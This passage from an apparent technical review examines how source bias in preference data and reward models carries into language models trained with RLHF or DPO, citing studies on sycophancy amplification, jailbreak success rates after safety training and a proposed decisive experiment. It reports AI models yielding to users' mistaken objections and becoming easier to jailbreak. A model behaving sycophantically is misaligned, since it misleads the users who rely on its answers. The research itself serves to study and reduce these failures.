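Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a recent adjustment for source. In March 2026, the site began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns, so in May Arena added a term to adjust for a shared company. Arena could do this because it knows who wrote every turn.

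### When a model fails the test

Testing can reveal that a model depends on source, but it does not fix the model. Badgeley and colleagues learned that their network could not detect hip fractures without help from other variables, but they still did not have one that could. They list several possible reasons why the Australian model succeeded, including more fractures in the training data, sharper images and a first step that cropped each image to the hip joint. They did not vary these one at a time, so the comparison does not show which ones a developer should copy.

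A developer whose reward model fails can choose another, restrict the model to uses where the dependence does little harm, or revise the training data. Choosing a model by counter-prior accuracy alone would be a mistake, because one that always picked the usual loser would score 100% on those pairs. Its balanced accuracy would be only 50%, the same as for a model that always picked the favourite. One of the corrected emotion models had already begun to lean towards the usual loser.

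## Whether the bias reaches the systems trained on it

A source bias in a reward model matters most if it changes the language models that developers train with that reward model. Training could remove the bias, pass it on or amplify it.

### From a bonus to behaviour

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a policy for high scores and penalises it for moving away from the model it started as, called the reference model. The policy that best balances the two is

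$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of writing response $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a policy writes in generator A's style 20% of the time, and the reward model gives those responses a bonus of 1.39 points but otherwise scores both styles alike. If $\beta$ is 1, the odds of A's style rise fourfold and its share goes to 50%. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the odds rise sixteenfold and the share goes to 80%.

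Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version of this for any feature of a response. If a share $p$ of the policy's responses have the feature, the change in $p$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so a policy that never writes like A would not start to. They tested the theory on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For 30% to 40% of prompts containing a mistake, public reward models gave higher average scores to responses that agreed than to responses that corrected the user. When they sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on these prompts as the number of samples grew, and less common on the others.

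Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when two responses are compared. Putting this into the usual loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

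Training therefore makes the chosen response $y_c$ more likely relative to the rejected response $y_r$, so any source bonus changes how the policy writes. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a lead of 1.39 points for A's response means that its probability relative to B's has grown about a millionfold. If each response has 200 tokens, this only requires raising the probability of each token in A's response by about 3.5% and lowering each one in B's by the same amount.

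### Safety training on a model's own answers

In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues used DPO to train six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, keeping the prompts fixed and varying the source of the responses. With 10,000 general prompts, the source changed each model's average over five benchmarks by at most two points, although the average could hide larger changes. One Mistral model scored 37% on MMLU after training on GPT-4o's answers and 43% after training on its own, but on a test of truthfulness it scored 50% with GPT-4o's answers and 39% with its own.

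With 10,000 prompts about safety, the source mattered a great deal. The researchers tried 100 harmful requests on each trained model and had GPT-4o rate the responses for harm from 1 to 5. They counted an attack as successful if the response scored a 5.

| Training pairs | Successful attacks, average | Range over the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of the model's own responses | 14% | 1–29% |
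| Best and worst from 11 models | 22% | 4–39% |
| Original pairs with human labels | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best and worst from six models of similar size | 28% | 3–45% |
| GPT-4o's response over the model's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| A larger model's response over the model's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| Human-chosen response over the model's own | 57% | 31–69% |

A reward model picked the best and worst responses for the three recipes described that way. In the last three recipes, each response's source determined its label.

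Training on own-response pairs gave every model its lowest attack success rate, and prompts from a second safety dataset produced the same pattern. But on an older test that looks for standard refusal phrases, attacks succeeded 54% of the time after training on own responses and 36% after training on the 11-model pool. Models trained on their own responses apparently often avoided harm without a stock refusal. Pairing GPT-4o's responses with the model's own did badly on both measures, with attacks succeeding 77% of the time on the older one.

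Wang and colleagues suspect that the models learned to recognise superficial features of the chosen responses. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, whereas it declined slowly when the model wrote them itself. A linear classifier could separate GPT-4o's responses from the model's own with almost no overlap. Across all models and recipes, attacks succeeded least often when chosen and rejected responses were moderately easy to separate. The researchers think pairs whose responses were very hard to separate may have contained too little information about safety.

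### Other explanations for the unsafe models

In the GPT-4o pairs, all the winners come from one source and all the losers from another, so a classifier that separates winners from losers is identifying the source. Its success shows that a model trained on these pairs could have used the source as a shortcut, but the classifier would do just as well if the harm had another cause.

One such cause is how the responses are labeled. When the model's own responses are always labeled as losers, so are its refusals of harmful requests, and training makes those refusals less likely even if GPT-4o also refused. Own-response pairs avoid this because the reward model can label a refusal as the winner. The fairest comparison in the table is therefore between the three recipes that use a reward model, where the difference is 8 to 14 points instead of 40.

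Another possible cause is distribution mismatch, which would do damage even if a response's source did not predict its label. A model may learn little from responses it would almost never write, or may change in unpredictable ways when training raises their probability. Wang and colleagues also suggest that safety depends on how closely the training data resemble the model's own output.

The researchers used the pairs with human-chosen responses to look for the responsible feature. Attacks succeeded 51% of the time without correction, 49% after they equalised average length, 60% after they removed formatting marks and 53% after they matched relevance to the prompt. These results rule out a simple fix, but they are weak evidence against source recognition, since word choice usually identifies a generator without any of these features.

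### Good models from confounded pairs

Complete confounding does not always ruin training. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports an average score of 63.4 for a recipe that labels responses by model size. The standard dataset for the same starting model, which has responses from much larger models and labels from GPT-4o, gave a slightly lower 63.0. The recipe also raised OLMo 2 7B from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's original preference data.

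The result depends on which response is labeled as preferred. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 63.9 to 64.3 when researchers trained it to prefer its own responses to a smaller Llama's, and fell to 63.2 when they reversed the labels. In 21 pairings of Qwen models, larger differences in quality generally led to better results, up to a difference of about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale.

However, the best recipe made the model much easier to jailbreak, or trick into answering harmful requests. Its average resistance on three tests fell from 90.1 to 74.7, compared with 79.1 for the standard dataset. Its refusal of plainly harmful requests did not change. The paper's explanation is that the larger Qwen model is itself easier to jailbreak than the smaller one (57.6 against 71.1), so the pairs trained the model to be less resistant. But resistance also fell, to 82.0, when the pairs came from two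 Llama models, the larger of which was harder to jailbreak. The prompts, which were the same in all these datasets, may be part of the reason.

*Olmo 3* combines preference pairs labelled by model size with pairs judged by GPT, because the two kinds improved different abilities. The best number of pairs also depended on the task.

Curci and colleagues got much worse results with data from single pairs of generators than with data from many generators. They trained OLMo 2 1B on the same prompts with different responses. The original data, which came from many generators and used an AI judge, raised the model's average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.14 points on average. During training, models agreed with the labels about 27% more often on single-pair data, but their benchmark scores did not improve to match. The generators were easy to tell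 apart even when length was ignored. On school mathematics problems, formatting alone separated the responses of two OLMo models with an AUC of 0.83, and those of another pair with an AUC of 1.00.

These results don't directly contradict *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, because the two studies used different generators, trained different models and tested them on different benchmarks. Curci and colleagues' main comparison changes the labelling method as well as the number of generators. They did not remove the stylistic differences and retrain, because they considered this impractical for such a varied dataset. Together, the studies suggest that models can learn useful skills from confounded pairs, but that success on general benchmarks reveals little about what else the models learn from them.

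### A habit that the pairs do not show

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a generator's habits reach the trained model. The researchers asked models 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study could answer, then objected to the correct answer in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" They scored each model by how often it switched to a wrong answer.

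OLMo 3 7B gave in 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards. Training only on the pairs labelled by model size raised the rate to 35%, while training only on the GPT-judged pairs produced less than half of the increase from training on all the pairs. In the pairs labelled by model size, Qwen3 32B's response is always preferred to Qwen3 0.6B's, and Qwen3 32B gives in 22.5 times as often.

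To test whether the generators were responsible, the researchers had nine models write new responses to the same prompts and trained 15 copies of OLMo on different pairings. The trained model's rate rose with

$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates at which the generators of the chosen and rejected responses give in. This one number explained 76% of the variation between the 15 models. When the researchers kept the original responses but reversed the labels, OLMo gave in only 0.6% of the time.

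The pairs contained almost nothing that resembled the behaviour. Only 4% were from conversations with more than one turn. Only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those had a sycophantic response. Removing up to 60,000 of the pairs that seemed most responsible did not help. A random 75,000 pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so the signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset.

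The DPO formula helps explain how this is possible. If generator C always wins against generator R, the reward that best predicts the labels is

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that each generator would write $y$. This is exactly what an ideal source detector would compute. It includes quality, because a correct answer is more likely to come from the better generator, but it also includes every other difference between them. A model trained towards this reward becomes more like C and less like R, perhaps even in situations that the prompts never covered.

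Six other training methods that contrast chosen with rejected responses had at least as large an effect as DPO. Training only to imitate the chosen responses had less than half the effect. The study covers one form of sycophancy in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It does not separate a generator's style from its quality, because reversing the labels reversed both.

### Which pairs can teach a source bonus

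Shapira and colleagues show that a reward model can learn a reward gap for a feature only from mixed pairs, in which one response has the feature and the other lacks it. When both responses have the feature, any extra reward for it cancels out, just as a source bonus cancels out in a same-source pair.

For a Bradley–Terry model that fits the annotators' preferences exactly, the average gap on a prompt is

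$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

where $y_1$ has the feature, $y_0$ lacks it, and the average is over mixed pairs. The analysis is about agreement, but the same algebra should apply if the feature is "generator A wrote this". Cross-source pairs are then the mixed pairs, and if A has an 80% chance of winning each of them, $B$ is the familiar 1.39 points.

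Win rates alone can be misleading because a few decisive losses can outweigh many narrow wins in $B$. If A has a 60% chance of winning each of nine comparisons and a 1% chance of winning a tenth, it wins 54% on average, but $B$ is about −0.1.

The result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any response any score. A real reward model generalises, so it can learn a source bonus indirectly. If long answers win the same-source pairs and A writes long answers, A's responses will score higher even if the data contain no comparisons between A and B.

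OLMo's sycophancy shows another limit. Blank and colleagues checked the pairs in which exactly one response endorsed a user's false premise, and that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time. By the mixed-pair argument, these pairs should have taught OLMo to correct users, but it became more likely to give in when users objected. These pairs were rare, and accepting a false premise is not quite the same as giving in to an objection. But nearly every pair in the dataset contained responses from two different sources, so training could transfer the generators' habits without examples of those habits.

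### Reward models from another family

A reward model can also fail in training because of how it relates to the policy. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after training | Picking the best of 16 responses |
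|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, trained on matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Two built on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Three built on Llama Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

The other three, most of which the researchers had made bad on purpose, did worse. The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were best at picking from a fixed set of Tulu's responses, but they hardly improved the policy.

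Mismatched prompts may explain the second row but not the third, since all three Llama-based models had trained on the matching prompts. Reward models give slightly higher scores to their own base model's writing, so a Llama-based one could pull Tulu towards Llama's style. It might also make more mistakes on the unusual responses that a policy produces during training. More simply, its scores may have a different scale, which would change the penalty's effective strength. The gap remained when the researchers tried a second penalty strength, but two settings do not rule this out. None of these explanations requires a source prior in the preference data.

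### The experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive experiment would keep the content and labels of the pairs fixed, change only which source's style is associated with winning, and measure the effect on the trained policy. The shop-name experiment used this design, but with names instead of writing styles. Tests on video generators trained with constructed pairs changed both the content and the source association.

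For text, a developer could start from the design that rewrites correct and incorrect answers in the styles of A and B, but vary how often the correct answer has each style. The correct answer would have A's style and the incorrect one B's in 80% of pairs in one dataset, 50% in a second and 20% in a third. The remaining pairs would swap the styles. The developer would then train several copies of the same model on each dataset, some with DPO and some with a reward model and reinforcement learning.

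If the copies differed only in how much they wrote like A, the bias would be mostly cosmetic. If both unbalanced datasets produced less accurate or less safe models than the balanced one, learning to recognize the source would have displaced learning about content. If all three did equally badly, distribution mismatch would be the better explanation, because the rewritten text would be equally unfamiliar in each. If the models picked up A's sycophancy along with its style, that would show style alone can transmit a habit that does not appear in the answers.

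The tests would need to be larger than most so far. With 100 harmful requests and a 30% success rate, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, as large as some of the differences between recipes in *More is Less*. With 1,000 requests, it would fall to just under three. The developer would also have to check that rewriting had not changed the answers' quality.
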